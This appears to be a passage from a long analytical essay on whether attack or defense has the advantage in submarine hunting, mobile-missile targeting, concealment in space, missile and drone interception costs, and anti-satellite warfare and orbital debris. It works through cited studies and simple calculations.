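Sound travels much farther, but its range varies widely. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, that estimated an American array on the seabed could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometers away and a fast one from 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship could detect the slow submarine from only 1 to 6 kilometers away. Noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that two carrying nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic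 in 2009.

A moving submarine can also move into an area the searchers have already covered. If T is the time needed to sweep the whole search area once, a random search finds a given submarine by time t with probability 1 − e^(−t/T). The searchers need about 3T for a 95 percent chance of finding that submarine, and about 5.6T for a 95 percent chance of finding all 14. They would also have to keep track of the first ones they found while looking for the rest.

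Submarines that hunt missile submarines risk being found themselves. If the defender's sensors find them three times as quickly as they find missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection 75 percent of the time. China and Russia use this advantage by keeping their missile submarines in defended waters near home, while the United States relies on the size of the open ocean to hide its own.

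Late in the Cold War, Soviet missile submarines failed to stay hidden. American attack submarines trailed them from port, and a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled knowing "exactly where they were." But the American submarines were then much quieter than the Soviet ones. Trailing would not work if both sides' submarines were equally quiet, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its advantage.

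### Whether the oceans will become transparent

Some analysts expect sensors to overcome these difficulties. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues argue in *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University report, that submarines may eventually have no adequate way to counter detection. David Stupples suggests in UK Defence Journal that AI could combine data from many kinds of sensors and make the oceans as transparent by the 2030s as radar made the skies. According to Graham and Singer in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, China is already building a five-layer network from the seabed to space. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that a system like this could reduce the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 percent, but adds that such claims have significant caveats.

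Recent technical assessments are much more skeptical. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that only one of the proposed technologies, AI analysis of passive sonar, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In a related seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he said that quantum sensors don't address the current technical limits, while lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances. Stefanick expects protection to improve faster than detection, partly because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters.

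Coy's thesis shows why a better magnetic sensor may not help much. By a simple formula, a sensor as sensitive as those that measure brain activity could detect a submarine from about 10 kilometers, compared with a claimed 1.2 kilometers for an existing military detector. But in an airborne test, the random fluctuations left after processing were about 100 times larger than the brain sensor's limit. At that noise level, the same formula gives a range of less than 3 kilometers.

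These assessments are convincing for the next few decades, but they are much weaker evidence about technological maturity. Coy reports an estimate that monitoring the oceans would take about a million floating detectors, even if each had a range of 10 kilometers. Building that many would be a huge project for any country today, but trivial for a civilization that can take stars apart. A billion detectors would sit about 600 meters apart, close enough to cover the whole ocean down to several hundred meters with the range claimed for today's detectors.

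Physics therefore does not guarantee that a large steel submarine can hide. The defender would have to sink the floats, jam them or deceive them with decoys. Deceiving them could be fairly easy, since a 100-turn coil that encloses 100 square meters and carries 100 amperes has about the same magnetic moment as the submarine that Coy models.

### Mobile missiles and the computers that hunt them

Missile launchers on trucks have less cover than submarines. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making nuclear forces in general more vulnerable. More accurate weapons have made hardening less useful, and better remote sensing has made forces harder to hide. They conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) considers their case about submarines partly speculative and thinks they may exaggerate the vulnerability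 of mobile missiles.

An attacker needs to watch a truck carrying a missile launcher almost continuously, preferably even while the attacker's missiles are in flight, because the truck can move after it is found. Suppose it can travel 60 kilometers per hour in any direction and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers. If the attacker's information is 3 minutes old when the warhead lands, one warhead can cover everywhere the truck could be. If the information is 30 minutes old, covering the larger area takes at least 100 warheads. Restricting the truck to roads would reduce that number.

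In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could persistently track China's DF-31 missile launchers if China took countermeasures. But he also thought the American arsenal was so large that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed. An attacker with enough weapons can make up for poor information by destroying a wider area. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the methods of hunting them as evolving together, so better detection leads to changes in how the missiles hide.

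Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI won't give the side searching for targets a decisive advantage over the side hiding them. Lin's review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains two of Geist's reasons. First, the data may be wrong because of faults or deliberate deception, so the attacker needs some theory of which data to ignore. Second, working out which situation on the ground best fits the data can take more computation than anyone can complete in time.

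Suppose satellites photograph 20 identical trucks at three different times. There are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match the trucks across the pictures. Computers can efficiently match trucks between two pictures, but no known method guarantees the best match quickly in every case with three or more. Lin points out that this concerns the worst case, and that ordinary cases or approximate answers may be much easier. Pictures taken every second would remove most of the difficulty, since no truck could move far between them. The limit on computation therefore helps the defender mainly when the defender can interrupt the attacker's view.

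Geist also expects AI to help the side that hides. A defender can test decoys and jammers against its own equipment, which it knows better than the attacker does. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines," which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Geist's argument is stronger when both sides have similarly capable AI, because a defender with much weaker AI might not know which fakes would fool its rival.

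### Waste heat in space

Space has no water to block a sensor's view, and any machine that works there must shed heat. A perfectly black surface of area A at temperature T radiates power P = σAT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. A habitat that uses 1 gigawatt needs 2.2 square kilometers of radiator at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and 81 times as much at 100 kelvin. The colder radiator gives off the same total power, but at longer wavelengths, which make a telescope's image blurrier.

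A telescope 10 kilometers wide, one light-year from the warmer habitat, would collect about 3,500 infrared photons from it per second. Even if natural sources added ten times as many, the habitat's signal would be about 18 standard deviations above the noise after one second. If the habitat's position were unknown, the telescope would have to search the whole sky, which contains about 10^19 patches of the smallest size it could resolve. With a trillion pixels and one second per view, the search would take about five months. The telescope would still have to distinguish the habitat from faint stars and distant galaxies.

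The habitat can hide by sending its heat away from the observer. Against a single rival in a known direction, it needs only a radiator that faces the other way and a cold shield on the near side. If the rival's sensors could be almost anywhere, the habitat must confine its heat to a narrow cone. Under the second law of thermodynamics, mirrors can't make that beam brighter than the radiator, so the opening through which the heat leaves must grow by a factor of 1/sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge. If θ is 1 degree, the 1-gigawatt habitat would need an opening of about 7,000 square kilometers. This would hide the heat from more than 99.99 percent of the sky, but a sensor inside the cone would see the habitat very clearly.

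A machine that does nothing has much less heat to shed. Far from any star, a weapon switched off long ago could cool almost to 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight alone would keep a dark object near 280 kelvin. Reserve weapons are therefore easier to hide in interstellar space, but they would take longer to reach anything from there.

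Relativistic projectiles cannot stay so cold because they run into gas. A 1-kilogram projectile that is 10 centimeters wide and moves at 90 percent of light speed might stay below 10 kelvin between galaxies, where there is about one atom per cubic meter. In the disk of a galaxy, with a million times as much gas, it would warm to roughly room temperature, even though most of each atom's energy would pass straight through it. The Doppler effect would make it look more than four times as hot from ahead, or well over 1,000 kelvin.

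In the earlier deflection example, a defender with lasers at the target had to spot such a projectile 19 light-days away. At that distance, a 10-kilometer telescope would collect about four photons per second from it. Detection would be possible with enough telescopes, but far from certain. This supports Millidge's view that projectiles become easier to notice as they enter a galaxy, though one entering from above or below the disk would cross less gas.

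Decoys can imitate a habitat's heat, and they need less power when the habitat hides more of its own. To copy a habitat that openly radiates 1 gigawatt, a decoy must also radiate 1 gigawatt. If the habitat hides all but 1 megawatt from its rival, a 1-megawatt heater is enough, and the defender could run 99 decoys on about a tenth of the power the habitat uses.

### A kilometer in Andromeda

Millidge estimates that resolving details 1 kilometer wide in Andromeda would take an array of telescopes about 100 astronomical units across. This is right for visible light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometers, where the diffraction limit gives about 96. The array would be about 1.3 times as wide as Pluto's orbit, not three times as he says. Resolving the same details using the heat from a room-temperature habitat, at a wavelength of 10 micrometers, would take an array about 1,900 astronomical units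 across.

An array this wide also has to collect enough light. One square kilometer of the Earth's surface reflects about 400 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. An array 2.5 million light-years away would need more than 5 million square kilometers of mirror to collect 100 photons a year from a patch that bright, and 365 times as much to collect them in a day.

A mature civilization could build these mirrors and use them to image a planet, because it could calculate the planet's motion in advance. But a habitat that changed course during the long exposure would blur, and the picture would also be 2.5 million years out of date. Wiblin's claim that distant civilizations could map the Earth is therefore plausible, but it doesn't follow that they could map every habitat scattered through a galaxy.

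### When both sides are perfect at hiding and seeking

Physics sets the minimum heat a working machine must shed and the rate at which signals weaken. But how many sensors a rival builds, how many decoys those sensors have to examine and how much noise the defender adds depend on the resources each side commits. A galaxy that uses all its starlight gives off about 10^37 watts of heat, so it can hardly hide its existence from a neighbor, but it may be able to hide where most of its important machines are.

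Weapons are easier to hide than the people or minds they protect, because a weapon can stay switched off until it is needed, while a habitat has to keep running. Hidden weapons help a defender retaliate but do not protect its habitats. An attacker can hide projectiles in the same way, at least until they reach denser gas.

If both sides have the best possible sensors and concealment, a defender that mainly wants to be able to strike back after an attack probably gains more than the attacker. The defender can watch the approaches to its own territory, while the attacker has to search all of that territory from far away and find nearly every weapon.

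## What it costs to intercept missiles and drones

A defender who finds an incoming weapon still needs an interceptor that can reach it in time. Hitting a warhead takes far less energy than withstanding its explosion, but interceptors often cost more than the weapons they destroy. Analysts compare these costs with the cost-exchange ratio, which is above 1 when countering each added weapon costs the defender more than adding it costs the attacker.

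### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, made this comparison a condition for deploying missile defenses in a speech to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985 (State Department, *Editorial Note*). He said a defense had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). According to Time, he required survivability because defenses that couldn't survive an attack would be tempting targets. The third condition means that adding defense must cost less than adding enough offense to overcome it, so the cost-exchange ratio must be below 1.

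Nitze's test counts only new spending because an arms race depends on what each side does next. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, said a week after the speech that the Soviets were threatening to build more long-range missiles if Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative went ahead. If the ratio were above 1, the Soviets could keep adding missiles for less than the United States would spend on defenses to keep up.

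Another version of the test appears in a 1980s press clipping held by the Reagan Library (2025). It compares the Soviet cost of overwhelming the defense with the American cost of maintaining it. Maintenance matters a lot for weapons in orbit, which wear out even if nobody attacks.

In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the cost ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose Reagan's program, because technology and doctrine, and therefore costs, keep changing. It was fair to warn against treating 1985 prices as permanent, but technology stops changing at technological maturity, so a defender with a bad ratio can't hope for a new invention to lower its costs.

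### How many interceptors each missile takes

Suppose each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying a missile. If the defender fires three and each hits or misses independently, the missile has a 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, chance of getting through. If an interceptor costs as much as a missile, the defender spends three times as much as the attacker, a cost-exchange ratio of 3.

Decoys make interception more expensive. If the missile releases nine decoys that the defender can't tell from the warhead, the defender needs 30 interceptors instead of three. If each decoy costs 1 percent as much as the missile, the attacker spends 1.09 times the cost of the missile, and the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's rises to about 28.

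Letting 2.7 percent of missiles through may be acceptable when they carry ordinary explosives, but at that rate an attack with ten nuclear missiles has a 24 percent chance of getting at least one through. The next table shows how many interceptors the defender needs to keep that chance below 1 percent.

| Missiles in the attack | Interceptors per missile | Total interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
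| 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The ratio therefore gets worse as the attack grows, even though the weapons are the same. The figures in the table also depend on interceptors failing independently. If one missile in 20 has a feature that fools every interceptor, at least 5 percent of the missiles will get through, however many interceptors the defender fires.

A defender with enough time can reduce the cost by firing one interceptor, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. If each interceptor misses 30 percent of the time, making up to three attempts takes 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 interceptors on average, and still lets only 2.7 percent through. A warhead from North Korea spends about 20 to 30 minutes coasting through space, but less than a minute falling through the atmosphere.

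### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of position

A defender has only the three to five minutes while an intercontinental missile's engines burn to hit it before it releases its decoys. Interceptors therefore have to be close to the launch site, and one option is to put them in orbit. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates how many orbiting interceptors the United States would need against North Korea.

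| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with liquid fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 with liquid fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 with solid fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 with solid fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are optimistic, since they assume that every interceptor works and leave Alaska and the northernmost cities undefended.

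The defender needs so many interceptors because a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place. It circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so an interceptor that is over North Korea now will soon be over the Pacific. The defender has to spread interceptors all the way around their orbits so that one is always close enough.

How close the interceptor has to be depends on how long the missile burns. The physicists assumed that an interceptor would have about 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuel missile and 120 seconds to reach the solid-fuel one. By a simple estimate, an interceptor that accelerates at ten times Earth's gravity to 4 kilometers per second covers about 800 kilometers in 220 seconds and 400 kilometers in 120 seconds. Halving the distance cuts the area each interceptor can defend to a quarter, so the defender needs four times as many interceptors,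 as the table shows.

The attacker also benefits from launching all its missiles at once, which costs nothing extra. New interceptors move into range about every 200 seconds, so a constellation built to stop one missile could stop ten if they came at least that far apart, but not if they came together.

The physicists estimated that an initial constellation of 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. They concluded that adding one more missile would cost the attacker about $20 million and force the defender to spend 1,000 times as much. Their figures give a ratio of roughly 500 to 900, but the defender would still spend far more than the attacker even if the error were much larger. They mention that the Starlink communications network costs about $3 million per tonne, including launch. If interceptors cost the same per tonne, the ratio would still be about 50.

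### The price of Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of orbiting interceptors in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against missile attacks from any country. The Pentagon calls the program Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Orbiting interceptors account for 60 percent of that.

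The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 space-based interceptors at an average of $22 million each, enough to engage ten missiles at a time with two shots at each. Defending against such an attack would therefore use only 20 interceptors, or one in 390. Air drag would bring each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

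The first 7,800 interceptors alone would cost about $17 billion per missile engaged, about 860 times the price of a $20 million missile. That is close to the physicists' result, although CBO made different assumptions. Cheaper rockets would not help much, because CBO already assumed a very low launch price and launches make up less than 5 percent of the interceptor layer's cost. Cheaper interceptors would help more. Finance.ua's *«Золотий купол» Трампа — трильйонна ставка на технології, яких ще не існує*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives a preliminary range of $5 million to $20 million for a mass-produced interceptor. Even at $5 million each, CBO's constellation would cost almost 200 times as much per missile engaged as the missile itself.

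The Pentagon estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says CBO priced older equipment that his design won't rely on, according to TribLive. CBO's David Mosher told senators in September 2026 that his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's system and that the real cost could be higher or lower (MeriTalk's *Sen King* reported the hearing). The two totals cover different systems and periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

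Guetlein has also narrowed the goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage due by 2028 will use existing equipment to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage, due by 2035, is supposed to add newer technology such as directed energy. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for orbiting interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

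The interceptors may never enter production. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein promised not to build them unless they are affordable, and that CBO found leaving them out would cut its total to $448 billion. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

CBO expected that Russia or China could overwhelm even the full system in a large attack, using missiles they already have, and that smaller countries might respond to the system by building more missiles. Nitze's test was meant to prevent this kind of arms race.

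### Ukraine's switch to cheap interceptors

Drones have made the same problem urgent for air defense. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, slow propeller-driven aircraft that carry a warhead into a fixed target. Estimates of their price range from about $20,000 to $70,000 or more. An American Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 114 drones at $35,000 each.

The Ukrainian air force reported that Russia launched 810 attack drones and decoys on the night of September 6–7, 2025, and said it stopped 747 of them, or 92 percent. Outsiders can't fully check such figures, which include drones lost to jamming. Using one Patriot missile for each of those 747 would have cost Ukraine about $3 billion. The attack itself cost perhaps $28 million, or less if many of the drones were cheap decoys.

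Ukraine instead relies on machine guns, jamming and, increasingly, small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each and two per interception, these drones could have stopped all 747 for about $4.5 million. Against a $35,000 drone, the cost-exchange ratio is about 0.17, which easily passes Nitze's test. This estimate excludes the cost of radars, crews and failed searches.

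This change came from better design and mass production, while the laws of physics stayed the same. Drones therefore do not naturally favor the attacker, even though Ukraine was at first firing expensive missiles at cheap drones.

Physics limits how far the cheap interceptors can reach. Suppose radar spots a drone 20 kilometers from its target, flying at 50 meters per second. The defender has 400 seconds, so an interceptor that flies at 80 meters per second can come from up to 32 kilometers away. Russia has begun to use jet-powered drones. Against one flying at 150 meters per second, the defender has 133 seconds, and the interceptor can come from only about 11 kilometers away. The defender needs nine times as many launch sites to protect the same area. The interceptor is also slower than the jet-powered drone, so it has to meet the drone from ahead and can't catch it after a miss.

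Ballistic missiles are even harder to intercept, and cheap interceptor drones can't catch them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September, after Russia apparently changed how the missiles maneuver near their targets. The monthly rates are based on few missiles, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a change in flight path can probably worsen the defender's cost ratio as much as a large change in price can.

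### Interceptors running low in the Middle East

In the Middle East, the supply of interceptors has mattered as much as their price. By January 2025, US Navy ships in the Red Sea had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles, mostly at drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. An SM-2 costs roughly $2 million and an SM-6 roughly $4 million, so the total was about $560 million.

In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent of them, and a former financial adviser to its military chief estimated that the night's defense cost more than $1 billion. In June 2025 Iran fired around 550 ballistic missiles over 12 days, and Israeli officials put their success rate at 80 to 90 percent. The officials had reason to emphasize success, and the rates leave out how many interceptors the defenders used for each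 missile.

The United States helped with THAAD, a system that hits ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere or just above it. CNN reported that American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors during those 12 days, and The Wall Street Journal reported more than 150. The interceptors cost about $13 million each, so 150 would cost almost $2 billion. Replacing them was the larger problem, because the United States had been buying only about a dozen a year. In January 2026 their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, agreed to expand production for all customers from 96 a year to 400.

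Israel's Iron Dome has a better record against simpler weapons. It reportedly destroys 80 to 90 percent of the short-range rockets it engages, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* warns that this is no evidence that Golden Dome would work. The rockets it intercepts are much slower than intercontinental missiles, and letting through 10 percent of nuclear warheads would do far more damage than letting through 10 percent of small explosives. Iron Dome also saves interceptors by ignoring rockets headed for open ground, which it could not do if an attacker had accurate missiles.

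Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons can't work over the long term. Lasers cost a few dollars per shot and are one possible answer at short range.

### What would remain at maturity

The cost-exchange ratio can be written as snc/m, where m is the cost of the attacker's weapon, c is the cost of an interceptor, n is the number of interceptors fired at each weapon, and s is the number of interceptors the defender must own for each one within reach of the weapon.

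Today's values of c and m depend on wages, small production runs and immature designs. A THAAD interceptor costs $13 million partly because a small workforce makes only a few of them. At maturity both sides could presumably automate production completely, leaving only the costs of energy, materials and the other goods the factories could have made instead. Today's prices, whichever side they favor, are therefore weak evidence about costs at maturity.

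The number s is different because it comes from geometry and time. Counting mass instead removes prices from the physicists' estimate. They assumed 600 kilograms for each interceptor and its support equipment, so the 550 interceptors needed for each additional liquid-fuel missile weigh 330 tonnes. An American Minuteman III missile weighs about 35 tonnes, so the ratio of defense to offense falls from several hundred to about 9.

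But those 330 tonnes have to be launched into orbit. A Falcon 9 rocket weighs about 550 tonnes and can carry 23 tonnes, so the launches would take nearly 8,000 tonnes of rockets, most of it propellant. Including the rockets, the ratio is more than 200. A civilization that built its interceptors in space from asteroids could avoid most of that launch mass, but it would still need hundreds of interceptors for every missile.

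Making rocket-powered interceptors faster doesn't solve this problem. Doubling their speed from 4 to 8 kilometers per second would cut the number needed by a factor of about three, since their reach would not quite double. But by the rocket equation, with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second, each interceptor would have almost four times the mass, so their total mass would rise. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society found that 4 kilometers per second gave its baseline system the lowest total mass. This physical limit applies to rockets that chase missiles from orbit, but not to lasers or to interceptors that wait beside their targets.

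The number n depends on both physics and design. To hit a target that keeps turning, an interceptor has to turn harder than the target. Under a common steering rule, proportional navigation, it may need three times the target's acceleration, although a better rule that accounts for the target's turn can halve this. Perfect sensors would also reduce n by exposing decoys, but a technologically mature attacker would have perfect decoys.

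Better technology could let either the attacker or the defender change several of these numbers at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI might enable a missile defense good enough to eliminate a rival's ability to strike back. Parity rules out such a technological lead, since the rival's missiles would have improved too.

Some of the physical limits on missile defense on Earth don't apply in interstellar space. Interceptors in low orbit move out of position because they circle a planet, while a habitat between the stars can keep its interceptors nearby. But the habitat has to guard a very large sphere, which would take 30 billion lasers for a radius of one light-day, according to the earlier estimate. In both cases, most of the defense goes unused during any one attack.

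### When a bad ratio is worth paying

A defender that fails Nitze's test can still be right to fire. If an interceptor costs c and prevents damage worth V with probability p, firing it is worthwhile when pV is greater than c, whatever the price of the weapon it is fired at. For example, a $4 million Patriot missile with a 70 percent chance of success is worth firing at a $35,000 drone that would otherwise do more than about $5.7 million of damage, as it might at a power station.

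The cost of interception matters if the attacker can keep going. Suppose the defender has 100 interceptors and the attacker can afford 1,000 drones. If the defender uses all its interceptors on the first 100 drones, it may have none left to stop a ballistic missile the next day. The price of an interceptor therefore understates the loss from firing it, which includes whatever the defender can no longer protect. For this reason, American planners worried more about running out of interceptors than about the $2 billion.

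A rich defender can tolerate a cost ratio that would exhaust a defender no richer than its attacker, because the same spending reduces the rich defender's welfare less. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish spending measured in money from spending measured in lost welfare, which is often more relevant but harder to measure.

Interception is also only one way to defend. Dam remarked in 1985 that nuclear weapons are a cheaper means of defense than conventional weapons, because the threat of retaliation can prevent an attack that would be very expensive to stop. A bad cost-exchange ratio for interceptors therefore doesn't prove that the overall balance favors the attacker, since a defender can retaliate, dig in, move or scatter instead.

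Scattering also reduces V. A city is worth defending at almost any ratio, because its people can't be replaced, but a scattered civilization that keeps copies of its minds loses much less when a habitat is destroyed. If a habitat takes 20 units to replace and stopping a projectile takes 30, the defender does better to let the projectile hit and then replace the habitat.

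## Whether satellites in Earth orbit can be defended

Satellites offer a test of scattering as a defense, because their owners have begun to replace a few expensive machines with thousands of cheap ones. Most of the new satellites go into low orbit, about 160 to 2,000 kilometers above the Earth, according to SIDC's *What floats around, comes around*. Military writers often describe space as offense-dominant, and their best examples come from low orbit.

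### Why a single satellite is easy to destroy

A satellite 550 kilometers up travels at about 7.6 kilometers per second. Gravity sets its path, so anyone who has tracked it can predict where it will be hours later. Moving to a very different orbit takes a lot of fuel. If the satellite's engine has an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second, tilting the orbit by 10 degrees burns fuel equal to more than a third of the satellite's mass.

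Townsend (2018), in *Space*, adds that a satellite that changes orbit may no longer be able to do its job, so an attacker can succeed just by threatening it. Armor is also a poor option because each kilogram of it leaves a kilogram less for equipment.

Objects in orbit collide at an average of 10 kilometers per second, according to Origo's *Megszólaltak a kutatók* (2026). At that speed, a 1-kilogram object carries 5 × 10^7 joules, about the energy of 12 kilograms of TNT. Even an aluminum ball 1 centimeter wide carries the energy of 17 grams of TNT, enough to wreck a satellite.

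The satellite's own speed supplies most of this energy, so the attacker only has to put a missile in its path. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired straight up needs a starting speed of about 3.2 kilometers per second to reach 550 kilometers. Putting a satellite into orbit at that height takes the equivalent of a starting speed of 8.2 kilometers per second, or almost seven times as much energy per kilogram.

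### Tests that destroyed satellites

The United States, Russia, China and India have each used a missile to destroy one of their own satellites. The table compares three of these tests.

| Test | Altitude | Trackable fragments | How long the debris lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | About 865 km | About 3,300 | Many pieces are still in orbit |
| India, 2019 | 285 km | More than 400 | Most fell within months |
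| Russia, 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within a few years |

The Chinese figure comes from Origo and the Indian one from FOD News' *ESA Space Environment Report*. US Space Command gave the Russian figure on the day of the test. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) repeats an earlier count for China of just over 2,000.

Altitude matters more than the number of fragments because air drag clears low orbits much faster than high ones. A fragment's path normally returns it to the height where the satellite broke up. Some Indian fragments flew above 1,000 kilometers, but on every orbit they dipped back to 285 kilometers or lower, where the air slowed them quickly. Most of the Chinese fragments never come that low. The European Space Agency's full 2026 report still lists them as a separate category among the objects that passed close to working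 satellites in 2025 (ESA, 2026).

Hyman's *Our increasingly cluttered skies* describes how Russia's test forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their return capsules. Accidents can be just as destructive. In 2009 a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided and broke into about 2,000 trackable pieces.

### How collisions cause more collisions

In 1978 the NASA researchers Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that fragments from one collision could cause others, in a cascade now called Kessler syndrome. A simple equation shows when this process sustains itself:

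dN/dt = A + ½pFN² − N/τ

Here N is the number of dangerous objects at a given altitude, and A is the number that launches and explosions add each year. The chance that any pair collides in a year is p, and each collision adds a net F objects. Drag removes an object after an average of τ years. There are about ½N² possible pairs, so collisions grow with the square of N, while losses to drag grow only in proportion to N.

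Suppose p is two in a billion, F is 1,000 and τ is 100 years. With 10,000 objects there is one collision every ten years, which adds 100 objects a year on average, and drag removes 100. If nothing else adds objects, 10,000 is the critical number. With 9,000 objects the total slowly falls, and with 11,000 it rises by about 11 in the first year and then faster each year. At a lower altitude where τ is only 5 years, the critical number is 200,000.

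New objects lower the threshold. In this example, if launches and explosions add more than 25 objects a year, the total keeps rising from any starting point. These numbers are invented, and the equation treats a bolt and a dead rocket as the same kind of object, while more detailed models separate them.

An attacker could push an orbit over the threshold for runaway debris growth with one burst of debris. In the model from *A Dynamical Systems Analysis of the Effects of the Launch Rate Distribution* (2022), low orbit recovered after a sudden addition of 29,000 pieces but not after 30,000. Even with 29,000, debris kept increasing for about 400 years before it began to decline. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) casts doubt on such a sharp limit, because in its model an unlucky run of collisions can start runaway growth by itself.

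### How crowded low orbit is now

ESA (2025) counted about 40,000 tracked objects in Earth orbit, of which 11,000 were active satellites. It also estimated more than 1.2 million pieces of debris over 1 centimeter wide, most of them too small to track. ESA (2026) reported that at least 4,000 more satellites and other payloads were added in 2025. It expects debris to keep increasing even if all launches stop. Its index of long-term strain, which compares current behavior with a scenario it considers acceptable, rose from about 4 to 50 in one year.

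In 2025 the debris specialists Hugh Lewis and Donald Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, recalculated the altitudes at which there are enough intact objects to cause runaway growth in debris. FOD News reports the result as nearly all altitudes from 520 to 1,000 kilometers, while Payload's *There Are Too Many Spacecraft in LEO* gives only 800 to 1,000. Both ranges include the altitude of China's anti-satellite test.

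A runaway in this sense can be very slow. Hugh Lewis told Hyman that people alive now might see a steady increase in collisions but no substantial change. According to Origo, an economic study found that the cascade would most likely occur between 2040 and 2184.

Collisions could come much sooner if satellites stopped dodging. The CRASH Clock is an estimate of how long it would take for a serious collision to occur if every operator lost the ability to maneuver. It was 121 days in 2018 and 2.5 days in a July 2026 study, according to FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days*. SpaceX's Starlink satellites alone made about 300,000 avoidance maneuvers in 2025, or roughly 30 each.

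### What counts as winning in orbit

Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that attackers have a growing advantage. He points out that in 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to destroy a failed satellite worth hundreds of millions. He also compares a $420 radio that jammed a drone's GPS signal at close range with the 24 satellites GPS needs for reliable worldwide coverage, which would cost $11.9 billion to buy new.

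Both comparisons set the cost of an attack against the price of the target, but measuring the offense-defense balance requires comparing it with the cost of protecting the target. The satellites also keep working for everyone outside the cheap radio's range. Goodman adds to the confusion by calling conditions offense-dominant when attack is easier than usual, even if defense is still easier than attack.

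*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from military theory. On land, a defender can hide, fortify a position and stay near its supplies, while an attacker gradually loses strength. Kleitz argues that defenders lose most of these advantages in space. He therefore recommends a "parallel offensive", in which a country defends itself by counterattacking immediately.

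A counterattack may deter an enemy or disrupt its next move, but it doesn't save the satellites already under attack. Relying on counterattack also leaves little time to find out what happened. Townsend warns that debris from another satellite could damage a missile-warning satellite and look like a deliberate strike, perhaps even the start of a nuclear war.

*The future of war in space is defensive*, an article in The Space Review, argues the opposite case and also relies on military theory, chiefly that of the nineteenth-century Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He held that a defender who prepares well, absorbs the first blow and then counterattacks has the stronger position. The article recommends hardened satellites, spares, decoys and better intelligence about what other countries' satellites are doing. It concedes that the satellites now in orbit can't provide such a defense.

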